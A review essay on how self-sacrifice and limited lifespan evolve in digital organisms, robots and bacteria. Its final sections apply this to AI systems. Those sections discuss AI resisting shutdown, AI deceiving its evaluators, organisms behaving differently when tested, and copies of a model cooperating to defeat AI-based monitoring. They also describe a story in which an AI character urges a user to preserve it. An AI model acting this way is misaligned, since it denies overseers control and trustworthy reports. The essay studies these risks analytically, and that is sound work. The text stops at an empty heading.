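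Sexual reproduction also reversed the result in the Martins model. Offspring could inherit a long life from one parent and useful mutations from the other, and they outcompeted both types. Sexual reproduction is less of a problem for the consumer model, where the benefit comes from nearby food rather than from other genes. A limited lifespan still evolved there if mates came from the same neighborhood (see the table above). Mating with anyone in the population removed it, as would any other form of wide mixing.

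Kowald and Kirkwood reproduced the main result of the consumer model but explained it differently. Consumers in the basic model cannot move. When one at the edge of a patch dies and leaves resource behind, that resource can spread to the site beyond, and the dead consumer's relatives can follow it. Death thus lets a lineage spread to food it could not otherwise reach.

To test this explanation, the researchers let consumers move and let the distance they moved evolve. As movement increased, q fell from about 0.13 to about 0.02. A little early death remained even when consumers moved 50 sites per step, but it declined when the researchers lowered the mutation rate. They concluded that mutation alone was maintaining it.

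### How the modelers answer

The 2015 preprint already included consumers that could move short distances, so its results bear on the criticism, although they were not a reply to it. Movement cut q from 0.185 to between 0.03 and 0.05. Mutation is a less likely explanation for the remaining q because Werfel and colleagues made mutations progressively smaller before measuring the final values.

The long-distance movement in Kowald and Kirkwood's test is harder to interpret. A consumer that moves 50 sites per step on a grid 250 sites wide soon leaves its relatives behind, and Werfel and colleagues also predict that a limited lifespan disappears in a mixed population. The result therefore fits both explanations. The results with short moves distinguish the explanations better and suggest that travel accounts for much of the benefit of dying, but perhaps not all of it.

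Kowald and Kirkwood agree with the other side that, in the original model, consumers give up part of their lives so that genetically related consumers can reach food. Under either explanation, death benefits carriers of the same genes. But Kowald and Kirkwood deny that this explains why animals age, since most animals can walk, swim or fly to new food.

Kowald and Kirkwood call the process kin selection. Werfel and colleagues disagree, arguing that kin selection concerns relatives alive at the same time, or at most the next few generations, while the benefits here can arrive hundreds of generations later. Hamilton's rule has no such time limit if b and c stand for final effects on reproduction. However, an observer who counted only an individual's offspring and grandchildren would conclude that the longer-lived mutants were winning.

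### Evidence from animals

When Werfel and colleagues added deaths from outside causes, such as predators, to the consumer model, the built-in death rate q evolved downward and the total death rate stayed about the same. The model therefore makes the unusual prediction that animals in dangerous places should age more slowly. Guppies that evolved with more predators do live longer, but Kowald and Kirkwood cite opposite evidence from opossums, water fleas, fruit flies, and comparisons among birds and mammals.

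Werfel and colleagues answer that the fruit flies lived in well-mixed laboratory populations, where their model also predicts the conventional result. They suggest that mainland opossums live shorter lives than those on a predator-free island simply because predators kill most of them before they can grow old. Each reply is reasonable, but together they leave the guppies as the main direct support for the prediction.

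Kowald and Kirkwood give even more weight to the fact that researchers have screened many thousands of animals for mutations that lengthen life and found none that abolishes aging. If aging were a program, they argue, some mutation should have switched it off. Werfel and colleagues reply that a trait with such a large advantage would have evolved reliable backups, so no single mutation could remove it. This is possible, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test, because the failure to find such a mutation no longer counts against it.

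Animals that breed once and then die are better candidates for programmed death. A female octopus normally dies after reproducing, but she can survive and mate again if a researcher removes her optic gland. This is hard to explain if exhaustion alone kills her. But it does not show that her death helps her relatives, which would require comparing how the offspring of treated and untreated animals fare in the wild.

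Evidence from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is similarly uncertain. *Innate Immunity as an Executor of the Programmed Death of Individual Organisms* cites it in support of phenoptosis, the biologist Vladimir Skulachev's name for the programmed death of whole organisms. Cold followed by rewarming switches on genes for protein-cutting enzymes that hasten the worms' death. The article also cites as support simulations of genetically identical worms on patchy food, conditions close to those in the consumer model. But the cold-shock experiments show only how the worms die, and a harmful side effect of a useful response to cold could look the same.

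## Tests in robots and bacteria

Researchers who study wild animals can rarely control relatedness or measure how much one animal's death helps its relatives. Experimenters can set both in robots, and in bacteria they can at least control how much the cells mix. If altruism appears in robots and bacteria under the same conditions as in digital organisms, the digital results are probably not a quirk of the software.

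### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept c points for itself or gave b points to the other seven robots, split equally. Sharing was therefore altruistic in the biological sense, although no robot gave up its life. Each robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the 33 connections in its neural network, so the same genome determined how it drove and whether it shared.

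After each generation, a program selected genomes to copy with a probability proportional to their robots' points, mutated them, and built 200 new groups. This let the researchers fix b and c exactly, which is almost impossible with animals. They fixed relatedness by cloning. A group of eight clones has an r of 1, and a group of seven clones and one outsider has an r of 0.75. In a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, on average 25 percent of a robot's groupmates are its clones, so r is about 0.25. If b is 1 and c is 0.25 in this last group, a robot that shares an item loses 0.25 points and its clones gain 0.25 on average, so sharing breaks even.

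Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), from 0.01 to 1, and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations. The genes started at random values, so the robots initially shared about half of the items they delivered. Under Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread if r is greater than c/b. Sharing rose to nearly 100 percent in all ten combinations where r was greater and fell close to zero in the eleven where r was smaller.

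In the other four combinations, r equaled c/b, and the average level of sharing did not differ significantly from its starting value. However, the variation between populations was more than ten times as large as in the combinations where r was above or below c/b, as expected if selection favored neither sharing nor keeping and the level of sharing changed by chance.

The results match the rule closely, but relatedness varied in steps of about 0.25, so the experiment could have missed an error of a few hundredths in the predicted threshold.

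The result is still informative because Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome even though the robots broke some of its original assumptions, which usually include that genes have small effects and act independently. In tests on evolved robots, more than 40 percent of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60 percent of cases, a mutation's effect on fitness depended on another gene.

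Other assumptions held because of the experiment's design. A shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared, so the experiment did not test the critics' example of a benefit that appears only when enough group members are altruists. New groups drew their genomes from the whole population, so, unlike in Taylor's model, relatives did not compete for the same few places. The points that robots gained and lost were therefore close to the final effects on reproduction that b and c stand for.

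A simpler experiment, in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, paired each robot with either its own clone or a random partner. Helping rose to high levels among the clones. In all ten populations with random partners, robots evolved to avoid helping, and helped less often than they would have by accident.

### Bacterial toxins in liquid and on agar

The *E. coli* strains that inspired Avida's exploding organisms kill rivals by bursting and releasing a toxin called colicin. Chao and Levin (1981), in *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria*, made toxin producers compete with sensitive cells in liquid and in soft agar, a gel that holds cells in place. In liquid, the producers had an advantage only when they made up more than about 2 percent of the population. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence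 and resistance evolution*, a later paper, reports that they could invade in agar from a starting share of 0.1 percent. It gives the threshold in liquid as 10 percent rather than 2, but both figures are far higher than the one for agar.

The reason is the same as in Avida. A colony of producers on agar clears a zone around itself and gets most of the food there, while in liquid all the cells in the flask share the food. The rough calculation for Avida's exploding organisms gave a threshold of about 4 percent in a well-mixed world. This is close to Chao and Levin's 2 percent partly by luck, because the threshold depends on how many rivals each dying organism kills.

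Cheaters also arise among toxin producers. A producer's clones carry a protein that makes them immune to the toxin, and a mutation can stop a cell from making the toxin without removing its immunity. These resistant cells resemble Avida's kin-cheaters. *Toxin production spontaneously becomes regulated by local cell density* reviews models that predict they will completely replace the producers in a well-mixed culture.

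Suicide can also become almost universal among cells that would die anyway. *The evolution of mass cell suicide in bacterial warfare* reports that about 94 percent of cells burst where two colonies of toxin-producing *E. coli* meet. Cells that could not burst still died when exposed to the rival toxin. Since a cell at the boundary would leave no more offspring if it did not burst, its suicide does not count as altruism, however much it helps the colony.

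### Suicide to stop a virus

Some bacteria kill themselves when a phage infects them. An infected cell would otherwise burst and release new phages that attack its neighbors. If it dies before the phage has finished copying itself, the infection stops there.

Refardt, Bergmiller and Kümmerli (2013), in *Altruism can evolve when relatedness is low*, studied suicide as a defense against infection in *E. coli* and found that selection favored it even when relatedness between the suicidal cells and the survivors approached zero. This fits Hamilton's rule because an infected cell is about to die anyway, so it gives up very few expected offspring (c) by killing itself. If the cell gives up 0.01 expected offspring and its neighbors leave 2 more as a result, the rule requires only that r exceed 0.005.

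Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2013), in *Evolution of suicide as a defence strategy against pathogens*, found stricter conditions for a different suicide gene, *Lit*. When phage T6 infects a cell that carries *Lit*, the gene's protein destroys a component the cell needs to make proteins, and the cell dies. Within 70 minutes, an infected culture without the gene released about 500 million phages per milliliter, while a culture with the gene released about 20.

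The researchers grew equal numbers of carriers and non-carriers on agar plates, added phage at points about 3 millimeters apart, and stirred some of the plates with steel beads. They measured fitness as the factor by which the ratio of carriers to non-carriers changed.

- After 30 seconds of stirring, the carriers' fitness was 2.81. From an equal start, they would end up as about 74 percent of the population.
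- Without stirring, the carriers lost. The phage spread too little for protection against it to matter much.
- After 24 hours of stirring under a layer of salt solution, which broke up the colonies, the carriers also lost. Non-carriers now shared in the protection.
- Without phage, the carriers' average fitness was 0.29 however much the researchers stirred, so carrying the gene was costly in itself.

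Each treatment had only three plates, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the winning case, about 0.9 to 4.7, includes 1, which would mean no advantage. The overall pattern is better supported than that single figure, because stirring had a statistically significant effect and the researchers' simulations also showed the greatest advantage at intermediate mixing.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether suicide needs relatives nearby, but the gene reduced the cells' fitness by different amounts. Berngruber's carriers were less fit even when no phage was present. The researchers suspect that they increased this loss by making the cells overproduce the protein. Refardt and colleagues describe the loss in their experiment as marginal.

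*Ecological determinants of altruism in prokaryote antivirus defense* (Biba, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading with a model of cells that kill themselves once they contain enough virus. In a well-mixed population, cells that never killed themselves replaced them in most of the environments tested. In 20 percent of the environments, suicide was neutral because the cells died only when they had almost no chance of dividing again. When migration linked many populations and larger populations sent out more migrants, suicidal cells took over in all five runs, although cells without suicide would have won inside any one isolated population. The Price equation describes this balance between competition within and between groups.

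Suicide that succeeds in a short experiment may not last. Fukuyo, Sasaki and Kobayashi (2012), in *Success of a suicidal defense strategy against infection in a structured habitat*, engineered a suicide response in *E. coli* and also found that it succeeded only with spatial structure. Phage mutants that did not trigger the suicide then appeared, as did bacteria that resisted infection without dying. Berngruber and colleagues expect that ordinary resistance may replace suicide in the long term. Avida's suicide experiments had no opponent like the phage. The organisms' neighbors could evolve, but the benefit of a suicide stayed fixed.

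### Cheaters that destroy their own population

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* shows what can happen when altruists fail to keep cheaters out. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into spores, which can survive the famine, while the others die or remain ordinary cells.

Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that cheaters have repeatedly spread in laboratory populations, sometimes causing large crashes and extinction.

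An invented example shows how a mutant can spread while driving its population toward extinction. Suppose that 5 percent of cells become spores when all of them cooperate, and that this percentage falls in proportion to the share of cooperators. Cheaters make three times as many spores per cell as the cooperators in their group. After each famine, the spores can multiply up to 50-fold, but the population cannot exceed its original size. If cheaters start at 1 percent, they make up 71 percent after five famines. From then on, fewer than 2 percent of cells become spores, too few for the population to recover its size. After ten famines, about one cell is left for every 100,000 at the start.

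Selection within the population favors cheating until the end. A single flask has no nearby regions of helpers that could expand into a selfish region, as they could in the tag simulations by Axelrod and colleagues.

Cooperators do not always lose to cheaters. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which a cooperative strain that cheaters had continuously exploited evolved to suppress them, probably with an inhibitory substance. Cheaters may also be able to exploit only some cooperators. Some can exploit the strain they descend from, but cooperators that evolved elsewhere can resist them, as the title of *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* indicates.

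*Myxococcus* populations can also go extinct without this kind of cheater. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, mixed nine natural strains in pairs. All nine made spores well on their own, but in most mixtures the strains harmed each other, and some populations died out.

### Cell death as a by-product

In the virus experiments, suicide clearly protected other cells, but the benefit is less certain for most single-celled organisms that can kill themselves. Nedelcu, Driscoll and colleagues (2011), in *On the Paradigm of Altruistic Suicide in the Unicellular World*, argue that biologists have been too quick to treat these deaths as altruism. A death can help neighbors without having evolved for that reason. For example, if stress kills damaged cells first, the population becomes healthier, but ordinary selection against weak individuals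 is enough to explain this.

They also object to the common argument that altruism should evolve easily in single-celled organisms because they reproduce by copying themselves, so their populations often consist of near-clones. Relatedness (r) can be zero in a well-mixed population, however alike its members are. *Toxin–antitoxins and sigma factors may optimize the fitness of free-living bacteria* still puts relatedness within bacterial populations at close to 1 because bacteria are highly clonal.

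Nedelcu and colleagues propose that death may instead be a harmful by-product of genes that keep cells alive. These genes may have come from parasites. Some small DNA elements in bacteria make a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote, so a cell that loses the element dies. The ancestors of mitochondria may also have been able to kill their hosts. Cells came to depend on these genes for other functions, such as controlling division or coping with hunger, but the genes can still kill them under severe stress. A mutant without the genes would survive that stress but do worse the rest of the time, so selection on individuals would keep them even if no death ever helped a relative.

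Experiments on yeast fit either explanation. Yeast cells without the gene for metacaspase, an enzyme with a role in cell death, survive some conditions that kill normal yeast. But they lose to normal yeast in long competitions. Some researchers concluded that cell death benefits the population by removing damaged cells. Nedelcu and colleagues point out that the mutants also contain more damaged protein when not under stress, so losing the gene may simply harm each cell.

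If cells keep the death program because it helps relatives, they should lose it after many generations in conditions where it no longer does, such as constant mixing. If it is a by-product, they should keep it. The program could also have begun as a harmful side effect and become altruism once cells began living among relatives. It would then resist cheating, because a mutant that lost the program would also lose the useful functions tied to it.

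The Avida experiments answer one part of this argument. Vostinar and colleagues showed that benefits to relatives are sufficient for self-sacrifice to evolve, since their suicide instruction spread only when it helped kin or harmed non-kin. The instruction had no other use, so it could not have spread as a by-product of some other benefit. An experimenter could test whether the by-product explanation is also sufficient by using an instruction that speeds up copying but occasionally kills the organism. If it persisted in a well-mixed population, both explanations would be sufficient, and no further digital experiment could determine which one is true of yeast. The answer depends on the history of yeast genes and on how closely related neighboring cells are in the wild. Nedelcu and colleagues say this relatedness is almost unknown for most species.

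The by-product explanation requires that cells do worse without the gene in normal conditions, but in experiments, *Lit* carriers did worse than non-carriers when there was no phage. This counts against the by-product explanation of *Lit*, at least in the laboratory and with the gene overactive. *Lit* sits in the remains of an old virus in the *E. coli* genome, and Berngruber and colleagues suggest that the virus may have helped the gene spread when the virus could still move between cells. That fits the proposal that death genes began as parasites, even if *Lit* now protects its carriers' relatives.

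### Digital, robot and bacterial results compared

| Condition | Digital organisms | Robots | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial structure | Suicide evolved more readily when offspring settled near their parents, and limited lifespan disappeared with thorough mixing | Not tested, because the researchers set relatedness by cloning | Chao and Levin: toxin producers did better in agar than in liquid. Berngruber and colleagues: a costly suicide gene won with brief mixing and lost with none or with thorough mixing |
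| Recognition | Vostinar and colleagues: suicide became common when it helped only close kin, and stayed rare when every neighbor counted as kin | Not needed, because enough groupmates were clones | Immunity to a strain's own toxin spares its clones. Suicide on infection helps any cell nearby |
| Size of benefit | Vostinar and colleagues compared only a fivefold change in speed with no change | Waibel and colleagues: sharing spread when r was greater than c/b | Refardt and colleagues: suicide at very low cost spread even with relatedness near zero |
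| Cheaters | They spread when suicides helped them as much as altruists, and never invaded under the strictest definition of kin | Selfish robots took over when r was less than c/b | *Myxococcus* cheaters spread and sometimes drove populations extinct, but one cooperative strain evolved to suppress them |

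## What selection among AI systems would preserve

Similar conditions determined whether self-sacrifice evolved in programs, robots and bacteria. People copy, modify and discard AI systems, so selection may act on them too. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will make the most influential AI systems selfish, and expects many of them to resist being switched off.

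### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behavior spreads its own information, often at the expense of others. The AI need not intend this, any more than a parasite does. To show that selection will act on AI at all, he uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: companies, armies and individual users want different things from AI, so many different systems will exist at once.
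- Retention: new systems resemble old ones, because developers adapt earlier versions or reuse their designs and training data.
- Differential fitness: some systems spread more than others because they are more accurate, cheaper or harder to remove.

Hendrycks expects this selection to be strong, because AI generations can be very short and the companies and states that use AI compete with one another. He also expects competition to undermine safety measures. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will usually do better.

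His argument about self-preservation compares an AI system that operators can easily deactivate with one so tied into their daily work that removing it would be costly. The second system is more likely to stay in use and spread.

### When being hard to remove helps a system spread

Lewontin's three conditions do not guarantee that selection will favor self-preservation. Avida populations meet these conditions, and suicide still spread in them when it helped close kin. A trait that helps a system last will spread only if it does not reduce the number of new copies the system makes by too much.

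Suppose customers end 20 percent of an easily removed system's deployments each month and start 30 new ones for every 100 in use. An entrenched system loses only 5 percent of its deployments a month, but customers are wary of it and start only 10 new ones for every 100 in use. In a growing market, the number of deployments is multiplied each month by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for the easily removed system and by 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 for the entrenched one. After two years, the first has grown almost tenfold and the second about threefold.

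The result reverses in a full market, where customers adopt a new system only when they drop an old one. As in a crowded world of digital organisms, the type with more lifetime offspring wins. The entrenched system leaves 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 offspring and the easily removed one leaves 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Hendrycks's comparison therefore holds if customers don't strongly prefer systems they can remove, or if the market has little room for new ones.

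### Kin selection, group selection and people

Hendrycks also asks whether the processes that produce altruism in nature could make AI systems kind to people. He argues that kin selection could not, because people and AI systems are not related, and expects it to make AI systems favor one another instead.

He reverses Hamilton's rule by mistake, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. The rule requires relatedness to be greater than that ratio, and his version would be easiest to meet between strangers. His conclusion about people still follows from the correct rule, because they do not carry an AI system's heritable traits and so their relatedness to it is zero.

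The conclusion that AI systems will favor one another is weaker. Hendrycks supports it by saying that people are more closely related to cows than to AI. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule is not overall similarity, so two models from rival companies may be alike in most ways and still have a relatedness of zero. An AI that helped every other AI would help its competitors as much as its copies. Suicide stayed rare among Avida organisms when it helped every neighbor in this way.

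Selection should therefore produce favoritism among copies of the same model more readily than solidarity among AI systems in general. Selection could favor that wider solidarity if the main competition were between AI systems and people, as Hendrycks expects in the long run. Even then, a system that accepted help and gave none would have an advantage over the helpers.

Hendrycks argues that AI-only groups will outcompete groups that include people unless the people add something. He also argues that competition between groups makes their members kinder to one another and more vicious to outsiders, as in chimpanzees. The digital experiments support this, since exploding organisms spared their kin and killed the other organisms nearby.

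For now, the groups that compete are companies and states, which contain both people and AI systems. Goldsby's tournaments favored organisms that slowed themselves down to do useful work, because the software copied every member of a winning group. Competition between companies could similarly favor AI systems that give up computing time for the company's benefit. This depends on people still adding value or deciding which systems to copy, and Hendrycks doubts that either will last.

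Helping people could also benefit an AI lineage directly if people do more to support it in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models aligned instances, which spend some of their resources on a service to people, and self-directed ones, which spend everything on replication. When conditions are risky, selection can favor a mixture of the two because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either type alone.

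For example, suppose that self-directed instances double in good periods but shrink to 0.4 of their number in bad ones, when AI systems need people's support, while the number of aligned instances stays constant. Over one good and one bad period, an entirely self-directed lineage multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and an entirely aligned one by 1. A lineage that always keeps equal numbers of both types multiplies by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05.

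The paper also finds that selection favors no alignment when targeting accuracy is below a minimum. This presumably means help has to reach the people who support the lineage in return, much as donations in Avida had to reach carriers of the donor's gene.

In an appendix, Hendrycks accepts that a selfish agent need not preserve itself, because it may sacrifice itself for others that carry similar information. He also calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic only toward other AI systems, so an agent that died for its copies would count as selfish. This usage fits the evidence from digital organisms, but it means that his main conclusion is about disregard for people and does not by itself imply that a particular AI will resist shutdown.

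### Wild evolution or domestication

The main reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but call those conditions minimal. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian depending on features such as how faithfully individuals are copied and how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next.

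AI development differs from typical biological evolution in several of these features. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a model inherits traits from many lines. They also make large changes deliberately, whereas mutations are mostly small and random. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent planning is the most important difference. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals to breed and may select for docility or obedience.

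Hendrycks rejects this distinction because he thinks the people who select AI systems are themselves under competitive pressure and mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce market competition is not blind selection, and compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation. Hendrycks reports that commercial aviation deaths in the United States fell by 95 percent in 20 years, and credits regulation for the fall. The case therefore shows that a competitive industry can become safer, but not that it would have done so without a regulator.

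*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the domestication argument. It argues that a drive for domination is typical of systems that had to compete for resources, while AI is selected for pleasing its users. It identifies the danger as sycophancy, in which an AI confirms whatever its user already believes.

A breeder can select only for what the breeder can observe. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that would spread. Ofria ran into the same problem when he tried to remove fast-replicating organisms from an Avida population, and some evolved to stop replicating only when they were in his test.

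Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could make highly capable AI systems a grave danger to people if those systems began to reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral."

### What people copy and what they discard

Predictions about AI survival depend on what "an AI" means. The weights are the numbers a neural network learned in training, and an instance is one running copy of the model. Stopping an instance does not delete its weights, and a developer can retire a set of weights while training a successor from them.

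*The Pando Problem*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the whole grove can also count as one organism. The essay considers several things that could count as an individual AI, including the conversation, the weights, the model family, the character (a stable personality such as the one users know as Claude) and even a loose collective of all current AI systems.

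The table applies the biological terms to five candidate units. Its predictions assume that the unit varies, that its traits pass to its copies, and that selection has had time to act.

| Unit | What counts as death | What counts as reproduction | How related the copies are | What selection would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Its task ends or an operator stops it | Someone starts another instance from the same weights | r is 1 when models compete with one another. With only one model, there is nothing to select between | Little effort to prolong one instance, and help for others of the same model |
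| Weights | Every stored copy is gone | Someone copies the file or trains it further | Copied files are identical, and further training makes them differ | Traits that lead people or agents to store and run more copies |
| Model line | Developers stop building on it | Developers train a successor from its weights, data or methods | Varies, because lines also borrow from one another | Readiness to give way to a successor, but protection of the line |
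| Prompts and code around the model | Nobody uses the text any longer | People or agents copy it into other systems | Exact or edited copies, with no fixed tie to any weights | Text that spreads easily, even if it harms the model that runs it |
| Character | No model produces it any longer | Someone trains another model on its conversations | Approximate | Traits that make users want to keep or recreate it |

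Instances resemble a body's somatic cells in some ways. They do the work, and what happens to one instance normally does not change the weights from which the next one starts. This separation is incomplete because developers can train later models on what instances wrote.

Characters could also spread by persuading users to help them. In a story that ChatGPT wrote for *The Pando Problem*, an AI character urges a user to save their conversations and train a freely available model on them, so that the character can survive on different weights. Hendrycks notes that people may protect an AI that pleads not to be turned off, whether or not it is sentient. Users' sympathy could therefore favor characters that resist being ended, even while developers prefer models that do not.

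*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) applies a similar list to language models by giving them different statements about what they are: weights, an instance, a model family, a goal or a preference. In the family version, the model ends only when no member of its lineage is left.

### How training changes a single policy

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens it to natural selection because it strengthens weight patterns that reduce errors and weakens others.

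Training is only loosely comparable to natural selection because it usually changes one policy (a set of rules for choosing actions) instead of replacing some individuals with the offspring of others. Training strengthens behavior that raises the score, regardless of how long any instance lasts or how many copies it leaves. The results therefore depend heavily on the details of the scoring and little on relatedness or group competition.

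Suppose a training task gives 10 points for finishing, and an operator stops one run in five early, leaving it with no points. A policy that avoids being stopped averages 10 points instead of 8, so training strengthens the avoidance. If stopped runs also score 10 points, the policy gains nothing by avoiding a stop. Training can thus produce self-preservation as a side effect of the scoring, without any competition between copies.

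Developers can also reward several systems together. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* notes that two different models could take turns in a conversation and receive a single reward, or that two instances of one model could solve separate parts of a mathematics problem and share the score. Training could then strengthen behavior that helps the joint result even if it worsens one participant's own part. The shared score would favor this behavior, as relatedness does in a colony of clones, even when the two systems have different weights.

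Another difference from natural selection is that current models learn to predict a vast amount of human writing before this training begins. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this gives them human-like concepts at an early stage, which may then shape their motivations. The same writing contains a great deal about people's wish to stay alive, so a model could learn to talk about self-preservation by imitating it.

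### How developers choose which models to build on

Developers select between models when they test several candidates, release some and build successors from the ones they like. This culls some models and copies others with modification, so it resembles breeding much more than gradient descent does.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a stage in which AI systems design their own successors. People still control the computing power, and a program's fitness is the amount that they allocate to its descendants. Harris measures long-run success by a lineage exponent,

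g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit

where Z(s) is the total size of a program's line after s generations. The exponent is the line's average growth factor per generation, and a line whose exponent is lower than that of the whole population eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

A program with less immediate success can have more descendants in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its later descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its later descendants have a fitness of 1.3. After five generations, A's line is slightly larger, by 2.93 to 2.86. After six, B's line leads by 3.71 to 3.22, and its lead keeps growing.

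Each program in this model exists for one generation and continues only if its line includes a copy of it, so Harris's results concern how the line changes over generations. Fitness need not rise, and can even fall to zero, because programs may design poor successors. It settles at the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

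Acceptance of shutdown spreads among AI systems if people give more computing power to lineages that show it and those lineages pass it on. Deception can spread in the same way. Harris finds that if a program gains fitness both from real capability and from misleading its evaluators, selection favors both. For example, a program that scores 7 points for capability and 2 for deception beats one that scores 8 for capability and none for deception, even though it is less capable.

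Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. In the example, this would make the more capable program win by 8 to 7. But it would remove any advantage for lines that accept shutdown, unless the task included an objective test of whether they do. Programs might behave differently during such a test, as Ofria's organisms did. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs cannot adjust their designs in response to what people do.

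### Agents that copy themselves

Of all AI systems, an agent that copied itself to other computers without permission would most closely resemble a digital organism. Its spread would depend on how quickly it copied itself, how often people deleted the copies, and how much computing power was available.

Exact copying limits how far such agents could evolve. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses replicate without any source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection. Competition between several such programs would favor the best of them but could not produce a better one. Agents would evolve further if they modified their descendants. Prompts and code are probably easier to change than weights, which need retraining, so they might account for most of the early variation.

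### Ending one copy and ending the whole line

These three processes lead to different predictions about shutdown. Among agents that copy themselves, selection against losing one instance would be weak. An agent with 1,000 copies loses 0.1 percent of its line when one copy stops, and the others can replace it. Losing the last copy would end the line, so selection would favor spreading copies over many machines and resisting any attempt to delete them all. Agents that could detect their copies might evolve to resist only when few remained, much as some Avida organisms evolved to count relatives before risking an explosion.

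Developers' choices could make acceptance of shutdown common. Suppose an instance gives up the rest of its work when an operator stops it, and customers respond to this reliability by starting two more instances of the same model. The lineage loses one instance and gains two, so the trait spreads. If customers instead come to trust AI in general, the two extra instances are divided among all models, and a model with a tenth of the market gains only 0.2 instances for each one it loses.

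Selection of this kind could not favor accepting the end of an entire line, since no descendants would remain to inherit the trait. But if developers always kept models that stopped when told to, those models might also accept the final shutdown of their line, because selection would never have favored treating it differently from other shutdowns.

Gradient training alone supports neither prediction. It could produce a model that resists every interruption or one that accepts them all, depending on how the developer scores interrupted runs.

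### Why sacrifice for a lineage does not protect people

Even if selection made individual instances willing to die, people would not necessarily be safer. In Avida, organisms that sacrificed themselves killed their neighbors in the process, and a worker bee dies defending its hive by stinging an intruder. An AI instance that put no weight on its own survival could take risks that a self-preserving one would avoid, and the threat of switching it off would not deter it.

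Willingness to sacrifice could also make AI systems harder to supervise. Many safety proposals use one AI to check another, on the assumption that the two are separate players. *The Pando Problem* compares this to a toothpick sword fight between your own two hands, which is easy to stage but hard to make real. It argues that similar systems can predict one another and so cooperate without communicating. Selection would also favor this cooperation if lineages whose copies covered for one another spread faster.

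Protecting a lineage need not harm people either. Boudry and Friederich note that domesticated species also carry "selfish replicators" in the technical sense that their genes spread, but that this does not make the animals selfish or domineering. A model line that spreads because it serves people well protects its future by continuing to do so. Protecting the line becomes dangerous when the line is in conflict with people who want to end it.

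### Self-preservation without selection

An AI could have reason to preserve itself even if selection had never acted on it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so preventing this serves its goal. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, because staying active is useful for almost any goal.

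Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, says that such a system may copy itself for protection, and that losing one copy matters less when many are running. He still expects each copy to preserve itself in most cases, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of any other's.

That reason is weaker for exact copies of one model, whose weights a computer can compare directly. Suppose a chess robot is 99 percent sure that a copy will pursue the goal as faithfully as it would, and that only one of them can run. Letting the copy run reduces the expected number of wins by at most about 1 percent, so even a small advantage in the copy's favor would be reason enough to give way.

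In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry disputes the general argument, saying that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, while natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures. However, his earlier paper with Friederich set the general argument aside as outside its scope, so that paper's criticisms of Hendrycks do not answer Omohundro.

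The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems pursue goals consistently enough for the argument to apply. *The Pando Problem* describes the behavior of current AI as fluid and dependent on context, which makes the chess robot a poor model of it. The argument would be stronger for a system that pursued one goal over a long period, but even that system would have a reason to stop if its goal included stopping on request. Digital organisms cannot resolve this disagreement, because nothing in them represents a goal.

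Omohundro's argument and the argument from selection sometimes predict different behavior. His chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Selection between lines would favor the change if the altered robot spread faster. The robot would also have reason to give way to a better chess-playing robot from a rival company, because they share a goal. Selection between lines would favor keeping the rival out, because the two robots don't share ancestry.

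## Evidence on self-preservation in language-model agents

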